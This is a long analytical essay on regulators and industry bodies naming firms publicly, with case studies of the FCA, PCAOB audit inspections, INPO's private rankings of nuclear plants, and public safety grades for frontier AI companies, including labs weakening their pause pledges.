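A firm that successfully challenges a fine can get its money back, but it cannot recover its reputation in the same way. British law reflects this by requiring the FCA to follow set procedures before it formally censures a firm in public. Announcing an investigation could do similar damage without those procedures. The law firm BCLP called the FCA's original public-interest test for such announcements almost entirely one-sided because it left out the interests of the firm under investigation.

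The FCA largely accepted this criticism. In its revised plan of November 2024, it made harm to the firm a central part of the test and promised firms at least 10 business days to respond to a draft announcement, plus two more before publication. An executive director would decide, with advice from a lawyer outside the investigation. The firm would have time to go to court, where a judge would typically hear the case in private. The policy would no longer allow the FCA to reveal an existing investigation that nobody else had made public.

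These changes would have given firms a better chance to object beforehand than they had with OSHA's press releases. They would have done less for employees. The FCA did not normally intend to name individuals, but respondents pointed out that outsiders could easily identify a founder or a head of compliance.

### Waiting for a finding

The revisions did not win over the industry. In February 2025 the Lords committee concluded that the FCA had not made a convincing case, and criticised it for refusing to publish a cost-benefit analysis. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, dropped the test a month later, citing "the lack of consensus" (Insurance Times, 2025). The FCA (2025) set out the decision in a letter to the House of Commons Treasury Committee.

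The opposition came largely from the firms the policy would have exposed. Of the 133 responses to the first consultation, 104 came from firms, industry bodies and professional advisers, and only 12 from consumer and non-profit organisations. A lack of consensus among these respondents was almost inevitable, though their objections may still be valid.

The rules that replaced the plan took effect on 3 June 2025. As the FCA's *Our Enforcement Guide and greater transparency of our enforcement investigations* (2025) explains, it still names a regulated firm under investigation only in exceptional circumstances, but it can now say more in three other situations:

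- It can name a business that it suspects of operating without authorisation, or of a crime linked to unregulated activity, to warn the public or help the investigation.
- It can confirm an investigation that the firm, an affiliated company or a public body has already revealed.
- It can describe an investigation without naming the firm, to educate the public or encourage other firms to comply.

The case for early naming is strongest for unregulated businesses, which the first exception covers. They account for over 60% of the FCA's investigations into firms, and the FCA cannot restrict them as it can a licensed bank. A customer who learns of a suspected fraud after three years will probably have lost the money already. For regulated firms, the FCA can often limit the harm by other means while it investigates, such as stopping a firm from taking on new customers. But the steelworkers still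 needed to know which advisers to avoid, and the new rules would have helped them only if their case had counted as exceptional or the investigations had become public in some other way.

The obvious alternative to early naming is to publish after a finding. This avoids most of the objections about error, and the delay weakens deterrence less if investigations are quick. The FCA fined Starling Bank after a 14-month investigation and Volkswagen Finance after 13 months. Industry groups used this as an argument against early naming, since other firms would learn much the same lesson from a public fine after a year. OSHA was faster in the Gainesville poultry case, issuing a press release three months after the inspection.

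Anonymous notices are a weaker substitute for naming firms. Other firms can learn from them what the regulator is looking for, and may come to think they are more likely to be caught. But an unnamed firm does not lose customers over its misconduct, so these notices do little to make managers fear for their own reputation. They can also harm other firms. Some respondents reminded the FCA that in 2014, news of its review of life insurers unsettled share prices across the sector, though no company was named.

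## Auditors and nuclear operators: naming in industries with few firms

Economists call the sector-wide reaction to the FCA's review of life insurers *contagion*, meaning that bad news about one firm, or about none in particular, lowers outsiders' opinion of the whole industry. The opposite effect is *competition*, in which the disgraced firm's customers move to its rivals. One builder's disgrace makes little difference to the thousands of others, but in an industry with four firms, one firm's disgrace can cost or earn the other three a lot of money.

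Lang and Stulz (1992) found that when a firm went bankrupt, its competitors' share prices fell by about 1% on average, but rose in concentrated industries whose firms had little debt. A press release usually leaves the named firm in business, so its rivals have less to gain than they would from a bankruptcy.

Naming one firm can make its rivals gain or lose money without giving them a reason to behave better. Suppose a regulator names one of four firms. Customers worth $60 million leave it for the other three, and general distrust of the industry costs each of the three $40 million. If customers can't tell which of the three is safest, each gains $20 million and loses $40 million however safe it is. If customers can tell, and all go to the safest firm, that firm ends up $20 million ahead and each of the other two ends up $40 million behind, so being the safest is worth $60 million.

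So competition improves peers only if outsiders can compare them. Contagion instead gives peers a reason to prevent each other's failures, because when customers can't tell the three firms apart, naming one leaves each $20 million worse off. Auditing and nuclear power are useful to compare because auditors compete for clients, while nuclear operators mainly share a risk.

### Twelve months to fix the problem

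The "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC) audit about 80% of the US stock market by value. That figure comes from CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) by George Kramer, a former lawyer at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, in 2002 after the collapses of Enron and WorldCom. It inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years.

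The PCAOB's reports have a public and a secret part. Part I, which the PCAOB publishes straight away, describes audits in which the firm did not gather enough evidence for its opinion, but does not name the audited companies. Part II criticises the firm's quality controls, such as how it trains and supervises its auditors. Under *15 USC 7214*, the PCAOB must keep a criticism secret if the firm deals with it to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report. Otherwise, the PCAOB publishes the criticism and names the firm publicly on its *Remediation* page.

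Publication can take much longer than a year. A firm can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, to review the decision in private. According to slides PCAOB staff prepared in 2026, the board has taken between four months and three years after the 12 months end to decide, so the public may learn of a weakness four years after inspectors reported it. The PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* warns that publication reflects only the firm's progress on those criticisms in those 12 months and does not rank it against other firms.

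The threat of publication does seem to make firms act. PCAOB staff reviewed decisions on 34 firms in *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*. Firms usually satisfied the board by combining measures, such as a new mandatory checklist, compulsory training with a test, and checks that staff followed both. Firms that repeated last year's training usually failed to satisfy it, and one held a course that only two of its seven reviewing partners attended. Firms were far more likely to satisfy the board on a first-time criticism than on a repeated one. However, the analysis doesn't compare these firms with any that faced no such threat.

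The delay gives a firm a strong reason to fix a weakness after inspectors find it, but a weaker reason to fix it before. In the terms of the compliance formula, leaving the weakness alone would cost pR on average if the PCAOB published at once. Under the 12-month rule, a firm that inspectors catch can still pay C for the fix, so the expected cost is at most

pC

Under the 12-month rule, a firm can avoid publicity by fixing a weakness after inspectors find it, so waiting for them never costs more on average than fixing the weakness in advance. Suppose the fix costs $10 million, the reputational penalty is $50 million, and inspectors have a 50% chance of finding the weakness. If findings were published immediately, a careless firm that left the weakness alone would lose $25 million on average, so it would make the fix. Under the 12-month rule, the firm waits, because it pays for the fix only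 if inspectors find the weakness, at an expected cost of $5 million.

Immediate publication has the opposite problem, because a firm has less to gain from fixing a fault once its name is already damaged. Yearly inspections make p high for the largest firms, so they can't put off fixes for long. But the rule does nothing for general deterrence, since rivals never hear of a criticism that the firm fixes in time.

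### Deloitte, and the censures that followed

The PCAOB can also bring disciplinary cases, separately from its inspection reports. Its first disciplinary order against a Big Four firm, on 10 December 2007, censured Deloitte over the firm's 2003 audit of Ligand Pharmaceuticals. Deloitte agreed to pay $1 million without admitting or denying the findings (PCAOB, 2007).

Boone, Khurana and Raman (2015), in *Did the 2007 PCAOB Disciplinary Order against Deloitte Impose Actual Costs*, compared Deloitte with the rest of the Big Four over the three years after the order. Deloitte became worse at keeping and winning clients, and its fees grew more slowly. But they found little or no sign that its audits differed in quality from its rivals', either before or after the order. Clients apparently punished a firm that was no worse than the others, without making it better. The study covers one firm and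 one event, in years that included the financial crisis, so other things that happened to Deloitte could explain part of the lost business.

The effect on clients did not last through later cases. In 2012 the PCAOB fined Ernst & Young $2 million over its audits of Medicis Pharmaceutical (PCAOB, 2012), and in 2013 it fined Deloitte the same amount for letting a suspended auditor keep working on public company audits. *Audit Market Response to PCAOB Censures of US Big 4 Firms* (2018), a follow-up to the 2015 study, found that investors and audit committees no longer reacted negatively. Each firm lost about 13 of every 1,000 clients, and Ernst & Young's fees grew faster. Each firm had annual US revenue of at least $20 billion, so its fine came to about 0.01% of a year's revenue, and the censure had to rely almost entirely on publicity to have any effect.

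To measure audit quality, the researchers looked at accruals, the part of a company's reported profit that has not yet arrived as cash. Managers can use accruals to flatter the accounts, and a good auditor should stop them. The measure is

unexplained accruals = |actual accruals − accruals predicted from sales growth, equipment and profit|

with everything as a share of the company's assets. Compared with KPMG's clients, the change among Ernst & Young's clients was −0.1% of assets, and the change among Deloitte's clients after its second censure was +0.7%. Neither differs reliably from zero. An auditor can miss a great deal without leaving a mark on this measure, so the result is better evidence that the censures did not transform the firms than that they did nothing.

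According to the study, the reaction vanished because clients learned from the first case that a censure reveals little about a firm's other audits. This kind of attention decay differs from the one that could affect OSHA, because clients may decide the news is not useful without forgetting it or tiring of it.

But some of the regulator's criticisms are informative. Aobdia, in *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firms' Quality Control System Deficiencies*, used data on firm-wide weaknesses and found that firms with more of them, mainly in how they performed audits, also did worse audits. Larger firms with more organisational weaknesses also spent more hours per audit and earned lower fees per hour. Clients learn more from a firm-wide pattern than from a single botched audit, but the 12-month rule hides that pattern.

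The public first saw Part II criticisms of a large firm, Deloitte, in October 2011, almost four years after the inspection. Inspectors had visited 18 Deloitte offices between March and November 2007, according to CFO, and their findings included that auditors accepted clients' forecasts without enough evidence. According to Treasury & Risk's *PCAOB Faults Deloitte on Audits* (2011), the board wrote that Deloitte's quality controls gave "cause for concern" and that its culture might tolerate poor audit methods. By October 2014 the PCAOB had published Part II criticisms of all the Big Four.

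How rivals reacted is the least studied question and the hardest to answer. Boone and his co-authors compared Deloitte with the other three firms, so if the censure had made all four more careful, the comparison would have shown no effect. Jin and Leslie made a similar argument about restaurants outside Los Angeles. The 2018 study partly answers this objection, because its conclusions generally held without a comparison group. Seeing Deloitte named did not get KPMG to fix all its own problems within the 12 months allowed. The board published its criticisms of KPMG in October 2014, and since decisions take up to three years, those 12 months must have ended in or after the month in which the Deloitte criticisms came out.

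KPMG also used leaked information to improve its inspection results. It hired people from the PCAOB, and they and a contact still working there passed it confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. The leaks became public in 2017. McKenna, Pevzner and colleagues used trial transcripts to identify the clients whose audits the leaks had compromised, and found that more clients left after the scandal broke (*Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss*). Restaurant inspectors in Los Angeles seem to have nudged scores up to 90. KPMG's staff cheated in a more organised way, but for much the same reason, since the published score mattered to the firm.

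### Clients who can't easily leave

A client that loses faith in its auditor has few alternatives. Independence rules stop a firm from auditing a company whose financial systems it designs or whose internal audits it carries out. A bank audited by Deloitte, with PwC working on its systems and KPMG helping with internal audit, can hire only Ernst & Young at short notice. Ernst & Young may audit the bank's main competitor, and its team would need a year or more to learn the business. If the regulator has also criticised Ernst & Young, the bank gains little by switching.

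Most of R here is the profit lost when clients leave, so R is small when they can't. Suppose a firm has 1,000 clients and earns $500,000 a year from each. For the same misconduct and publicity, it would lose $6.5 million a year if 13 clients left for good, but $65 million a year if 130 were able to leave and did.

Small audit firms are a contrast because their clients have many alternatives. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* examined 158 published reports from 2004 to 2012 and found that most dismissals and resignations of the criticised firms came within a year of publication. Firms with more published weaknesses were more likely to leave the market for public company audits. *Audit Quality Following Regulatory Enforcement* cites Nagy (2014) among the studies that found auditors lost market share or clients after accounting scandals, disciplinary action or misreporting. Ordinary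 inspection findings seem to matter less. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, a paper on the PCAOB's website, cites Lennox and Pittman (2010) as finding no significant loss of market share after unfavourable reports.

A doctoral thesis by Erinc at Bocconi University found that companies prefer auditors with better inspection results, other things being equal. *Market-Based Incentives Audit Quality*, by Acito, Amel-Zadeh and colleagues, found that when investors could work out which company's audit had been inspected, that company's shares rose after a clean inspection and fell after a bad one. A small auditor has so few clients that investors can guess which one was involved, but a finding about an unnamed client of a Big Four firm could concern almost any of hundreds of companies.

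Investors rely on the audit, but the company pays for it, and its managers may prefer an auditor who asks fewer questions. A regulator that publicly criticises an audit firm for being too lenient could even attract such companies to the firm. Audit committees, made up of directors independent of management, exist partly to stop managers from choosing a lenient auditor.

Audit clients can switch firms quickly when they have to. After prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen over Enron in March 2002, its clients left within months, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that year. Its rivals gained clients, partners and fees. But Andersen's collapse left four large firms instead of five, and the authorities have been wary of losing another. In 2005 prosecutors settled a criminal tax-shelter case against KPMG instead of taking the firm to trial, and many observers attributed the decision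 to fear of being left with only three. A firm that knows the government can't let it collapse has less to fear from any sanction, including publicity.

### Published scores and a weaker regulator

Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, relies less on secrecy. It has published yearly inspection results for each of the largest firms, including the share of audits that needed no more than limited improvements, so newspapers can rank the firms the same day. In June 2018 it reported that half of the inspected KPMG audits of large listed companies needed more than limited improvements, and it put the firm under closer supervision. In 2021 it criticised KPMG's bank audits for the third year in a row, after which KPMG's results improved.

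KPMG had several years of bad headlines before it improved. It was also put under extra supervision, and nobody can say how much each contributed. The British case suggests that public comparison can work slowly, or that it does not work without more inspections.

American results have improved much faster. By Kramer's figures, in both 2022 and 2023, 26% of the Big Four audits that the PCAOB inspected had serious deficiencies, meaning that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The rate fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. The PCAOB reviewed 64 audits at each firm in 2025, and Kramer calculates that the overall improvement from 2024 to 2025 would occur by chance only once in 14,000 times.

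The change may have come from the regulator. Since the start of the second Trump administration, the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Firms can challenge draft findings before publication, and both the challenge and its outcome stay secret. The board approved all four reports on the same day in 2025, but in 2026 their dates ranged from 21 May for Deloitte and KPMG to 22 July for Ernst & Young. Kramer suspects that some firms got findings removed, though he admits that this is speculation about a process he can't see. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) describes an October PCAOB staff report that found continued improvement across a broad range of firms. Because the PCAOB wrote that report itself, it can't settle whether the change came from the regulator.

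The PCAOB allows a firm to tell its clients about findings that the public never sees, and Kramer suggests that audit committees ask for the draft report and any letters contesting it. Large clients may therefore know about a Part II criticism well before publication, which would give them another reason not to react when it comes out.

The 12-month rule remains in force, and the PCAOB can't abolish it because Congress wrote it into law. In May 2026 the board announced an advisory council on modernising inspections and was considering a shift from checking individual audits to grading whole systems of quality control, according to Bramwell's *PCAOB Establishes Inspections Modernization Council* (2026). The 2026 staff slides propose deciding within four to nine months whether a firm has fixed a criticism, but the board has not adopted this. A new quality-control standard takes effect on 15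 December 2026, according to Hagy's *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000* (2026). It requires firms to evaluate their own systems every year. If inspectors focus on those systems, a larger share of their findings could fall under the secrecy rule.

### Ranking nuclear plants behind closed doors

The US nuclear industry built a system in which firms name one another, but only in private. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Utilities realized that one operator's mistakes could threaten all of them, and by the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that ran a commercial reactor joined.

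INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years, including staff from other companies' plants. The team watches operators at work, examines maintenance and training, and grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO shows its report to the company and does not publish it. INPO's supporters argue that operators would hide problems from the team if its findings were published.

At a yearly conference, INPO shows chief executives how they rank, from best to worst, in a closed session, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Everyone in the room understands what a bad grade means and would suffer from an accident at the plant that received it. The grades also affect what companies pay for property insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own. If a badly run plant has an accident, the other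 owners bear part of the cost, so they have a direct interest in charging it more.

Strictly, this is not a publicity sanction, because the public learns nothing. But it works through some of the same motives, especially the concern for prestige that Fisse and Braithwaite found among executives, and the insurance premium gives peers' disapproval a financial cost.

### Peach Bottom

The best-known test of the system was at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. According to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, INPO evaluators found "clear evidence of declining performance" there in December 1984 and described the problems as longstanding. In 1985 an inspector from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, saw an operator dozing at the controls.

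Little seems to have changed after INPO's evaluation. Twenty-seven months later, on 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping and playing video games on shift. INPO's president, Zack Pate, then criticized the company's management to its chief executive and directors, and told them the plant had embarrassed the whole industry. In early 1988 the company's chief executive and its president both announced that they were leaving. The plant restarted in 1989.

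Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), treats INPO as a surprising success of self-regulation, and Peach Bottom shows why. INPO had identified the failing management years earlier, and its intervention influenced Philadelphia Electric's directors because it spoke for the rest of the industry. Any other chief executive who saw his plant near the bottom of the ranking would have remembered what happened to the chief executive of Philadelphia Electric.

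But the ranking had failed for more than two years by the time the NRC stepped in. When Pate pressed the directors, their plant had been earning nothing for months, newspapers had reported the sleeping operators, and the NRC would not allow a restart without a change of management. The episode is good evidence that peers can push out weak managers once a regulator has closed the plant, but it is also evidence that a confidential grade is not enough.

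### Did the rankings make plants safer?

American plants did become more reliable. US reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, according to the federal Energy Information Administration. Sudden automatic shutdowns, which happen when a reactor's safety systems detect trouble, fell by well over half during the 1980s, INPO's first decade. Shutdowns are the better measure for judging Rees's argument, since a plant can raise its output without becoming safer.

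The timing fits several other explanations equally well. The NRC ordered extensive changes to equipment, training and emergency planning after Three Mile Island. It also graded plants publicly from 1980 and kept a public list of problem plants from 1986, so the industry faced public naming as well as INPO's private naming. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), usually a critic of the NRC, credits the agency's interventions with restoring a good safety culture at several plants. In *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) takes nearly the opposite view. It accuses the NRC of giving way to the industry, and quotes a commissioner who said in 1985 that most of his colleagues were openly hostile to their regulatory mission. If POGO is right, INPO deserves more of the credit for any improvement.

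Money also mattered. A reactor costs nearly as much when shut down as when running, so every unplanned shutdown is expensive. From the late 1990s many plants began to sell power at market prices, which made reliability still more valuable. Catherine Hausman, in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), found that safety did not get worse at plants that utilities sold off in this period, and by some measures improved. Some of the worst plants closed, which raised the industry's average safety without making any plant safer. Many reactors were also new in 1980, and their crews were still learning to run them.

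Besides ranking, INPO spread lessons from each plant's accidents and near misses to the others and accredited training programmes. A plant might therefore have improved after a bad evaluation because its managers were ashamed or because they received good advice. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing plants just above and just below a grade boundary, as Johnson did with OSHA's fines, but outsiders can't see the grades. Without the grades or any non-members for comparison, researchers still rely mainly on Rees's interviews and case histories. These show convincingly that executives cared about the ranking, but give much weaker support for the claim that it caused the national improvement.

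### Why utilities policed one another

Nuclear utilities had unusually strong reasons to care about the weakest operator among them. After Three Mile Island, the NRC had other reactors of the same design shut down for changes, so the accident cost their owners money even if they lost no customers. In the 1980s most utilities were also local monopolies. A company in Illinois could not win customers from a disgraced one in Pennsylvania, so it had nothing to lose by sharing what it knew about running a reactor.

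Contagion alone would not have made each plant safe. Suppose an accident anywhere would cost each of 50 utilities $500 million, and one of them could cut the chance of an accident by one percentage point for $30 million. It would expect to save only 0.01 × $500 million = $5 million itself, so it wouldn't pay for the precaution, even though the 50 together would expect to save $250 million. Each utility is better off if all of them have to take the precaution, so they have a reason to set up a body that can press the reluctant ones. With only four firms, each would get a quarter of the total benefit from its own precaution instead of a fiftieth, and the other three could watch it more easily.

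Auditors also tried to police one another. Before 2002 the large firms reviewed each other's work under a scheme run by their profession, and in about 25 years no large firm failed a review. Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report around the time Enron collapsed. Each reviewer knew that another firm would soon review it, and no review could lead to a higher insurance bill or a shutdown. The Enron and WorldCom scandals hurt the whole profession, because Congress replaced its self-regulation with the PCAOB. But that penalty came once and late, and the surviving firms gained Andersen's clients in compensation.

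Operators take INPO's grades seriously partly because the NRC can close a plant, but INPO and the NRC can miss the same problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up over several years, and neither INPO's evaluators nor the NRC's inspectors had noticed it.

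## Public safety grades for AI companies

INPO's teams watch nuclear operators at work and keep their grades private. Since 2024, non-profit groups and academics have published safety grades for frontier AI labs, but unlike INPO they can see little more than the labs choose to disclose. They also have no power to fine or close a lab, so a bad grade can matter only if customers, staff, investors or officials react to it.

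These grades, like the hygiene cards in Los Angeles restaurants, are ratings rather than publicity sanctions. Unlike a restaurant there, an AI company doesn't have to display its grade and can refuse to answer the graders' questions.

### What the companies promised

Some grades are based on how well companies keep their own promises. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and report publicly on capabilities and risks. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

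The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept these promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had passed. Two of the researchers scored all 480 cases separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company passed 53% of the tests. OpenAI passed 25 and Apple passed four. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights.

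These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that guarded its model weights perfectly but published nothing about it would score zero, though it might have good security reasons not to publish. Fourteen companies got full marks for helping people recognise AI-generated sound and images, eight of them because they make no models that produce either.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, a promise that is easier to check. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one and that 13 more companies had signalled they would publish theirs by February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) later found twelve frameworks and listed six companies that had made the promise but published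 nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

Stelling and her co-authors scored the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may". The table shows their results alongside the White House scores for the same companies.

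| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| G42 | did not sign | 24% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 16% |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% |
| Magic | did not sign | 11% |
| Naver | did not sign | 10% |
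| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The median framework scored 18%, which is unsurprising because the criteria describe practices that older industries took decades to develop. It is more telling that a company could have scored 54% by copying the best published answer to each criterion. Even that score may be too generous to the industry, because 16 of the 65 best answers came from companies outside the leading five. Companies with less capable models can promise more because they are less likely to have to keep those promises. SaferAI, the group behind the study, also helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third.

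### How the AI Safety Index makes its grades

Those two studies each scored the companies once. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has graded the leading companies four times since December 2024. Its AI Safety Index is the closest thing to repeated public naming of AI labs.

The institute's staff first collect evidence on several dozen indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release. They use company documents, test results, news reports and a questionnaire that companies can decline to answer. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling systems that could exceed human abilities), governance and information sharing. A panel of outside experts then gives each company a letter grade in each domain, weighing the indicators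 as they see fit. Each expert grades only some of the domains. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averages them:

score = (sum of the six domain averages) ÷ 6

All six domains count equally, so thorough documentation can make up for having no plan to control a dangerous system. A company with a B (3.0) in three domains and an F in the other three would score 1.5.

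The table gives every company's score and grade from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024*, *AI Safety Index Summer 2025*, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
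| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) |

The average score of the six companies graded in all four editions rose from 1.25 to 1.57 and then 1.74, before falling to 1.63 in the latest edition. More than half of the rise came between the first two editions.

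The letter grades can mislead because the institute rounds down. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to the C+ (2.3) it received. OpenAI appears to have slipped from a C+ to a C in 2026, but its score fell by only 0.03. The new score is so close to the boundary that the report lists a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

Companies can also dispute the graders' authority. Axios reports in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies that release their models' weights, since their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. An Index grade is the opinion of experts whose individual marks stay confidential. By contrast, an employer can contest the finding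 in an OSHA release before a review commission independent of OSHA.

Graders also disagree on the ranking below the top two places. Stelling and her co-authors put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, while the AI Lab Watch scorecard gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. As with auditors, customers can reward the safest firm only if they can tell which one it is. The agreement that Anthropic and OpenAI lead is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Index takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI.

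### What companies did after a grade

The clearest change is in which companies answer the Index's questionnaire. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not answer it for the July 2025 edition but did for the next one. Meta followed in 2026, after the institute had advised it to. Answering is one of the indicators for information sharing, the domain in which Meta's grade rose most, from D- to D+.

The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the growing participation "shows that they care". The institute's December 2025 press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), described five companies as taking part for the first time, but OpenAI and xAI had answered the questionnaire before. xAI answered for the first three editions, never scored better than a D, and did not answer for the fourth. A company that expects a bad grade either way gains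 little by helping the graders. Answering a questionnaire also takes little effort, so it is weak evidence that a company would make an expensive change for a better grade.

Whistleblower policies are a better test, since publishing one invites employees and outsiders to hold the company to it. By July 2025, OpenAI was the only one of seven graded companies to have published its full policy, but the pressure to do so came from the press. In May 2024 it faced an outcry over a rule that made departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned, according to The Information. Whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate, and OpenAI dropped the rule. The Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI published its policy only after those media reports.

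The OpenAI case resembles an OSHA press release more than any grade does. Reporters exposed a specific practice that employees could recognise as unfair, and OpenAI needs to be able to recruit staff. But OpenAI may have changed course partly because of the complaint to the SEC, not only to protect its reputation.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to match OpenAI by publishing their whistleblowing policies. Its November evidence sheet, *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), records that Anthropic still had no public policy but planned to share more soon. The December edition of the institute's safety grades made this plan public. By about two weeks later, Anthropic had published a policy covering suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's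 *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

This is the best case for the Index, but Anthropic had at least two other reasons to act. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports people who report problems at AI companies, was running its own campaign for companies to publish their policies. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, was also about to take effect with its whistleblower protections. Anthropic published its plan for complying with the law, *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), a day after the initiative's post.

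Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta received the same advice. None of them had published a full policy by June 2026, though Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed some details. One company, which The Information did not name, answered the whistleblower campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

It is even harder to credit the grades for new safety frameworks, because companies had already promised them at Seoul. A published framework can also be weaker than its draft, as xAI's was. In July 2025 the institute advised xAI to strengthen its draft framework, and the company published a final version in August. The draft had promised that outside experts would test the company's safeguards. Stelling and her co-authors found no such promise in the final version, only a statement that xAI "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. The final version also omitted the draft's specific danger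 thresholds, which xAI's Grok 4 model had exceeded in hacking tests.

The December 2025 edition of the Index listed xAI's publication of a framework as progress, and the company's grade for safety frameworks stayed at D+. A panel judging eight companies on 35 indicators can easily miss a change from "would" to "may", or decide that it matters less than having a final document.

In July 2025 the institute advised Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, to publish the framework it had promised at Seoul, and it gave similar advice in December. By June 2026 Z.ai still had not published one.

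### The retreat from pause pledges

The most serious promise in the early safety frameworks was that a company would pause development or deployment, whatever its competitors did, if a model reached a danger threshold before the company had adequate safeguards. The July 2026 reviewers found that the four highest-graded companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or abandoned such pledges.

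Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. The reviewers described its replacement as a "consideration" of pausing that depends on competitors. They also noted that OpenAI's updated framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had backslid on its pause commitments.

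A company can have honest reasons for changing its safety framework. A lab that stops alone may lose customers to less careful rivals, and a threshold written in 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Stelling and her co-authors criticised xAI for changing its framework without explanation, but credited Anthropic with explaining its change at length. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a coordinated slowdown or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. But the Future of Life Institute points out that these proposals require several companies, including some in China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify, and that no company has offered to go first.

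Conditional pledges are much harder to enforce through publicity than firm ones. If a company promises to pause at a threshold and then carries on, a journalist can name it and quote the promise. But a company that promised only to consider pausing in light of what competitors do can carry on without breaking its word, and each company can point to the others. Stelling and her co-authors raise the same problem about phrases such as "as appropriate", which leave outsiders unable to tell whether a company has kept a commitment.

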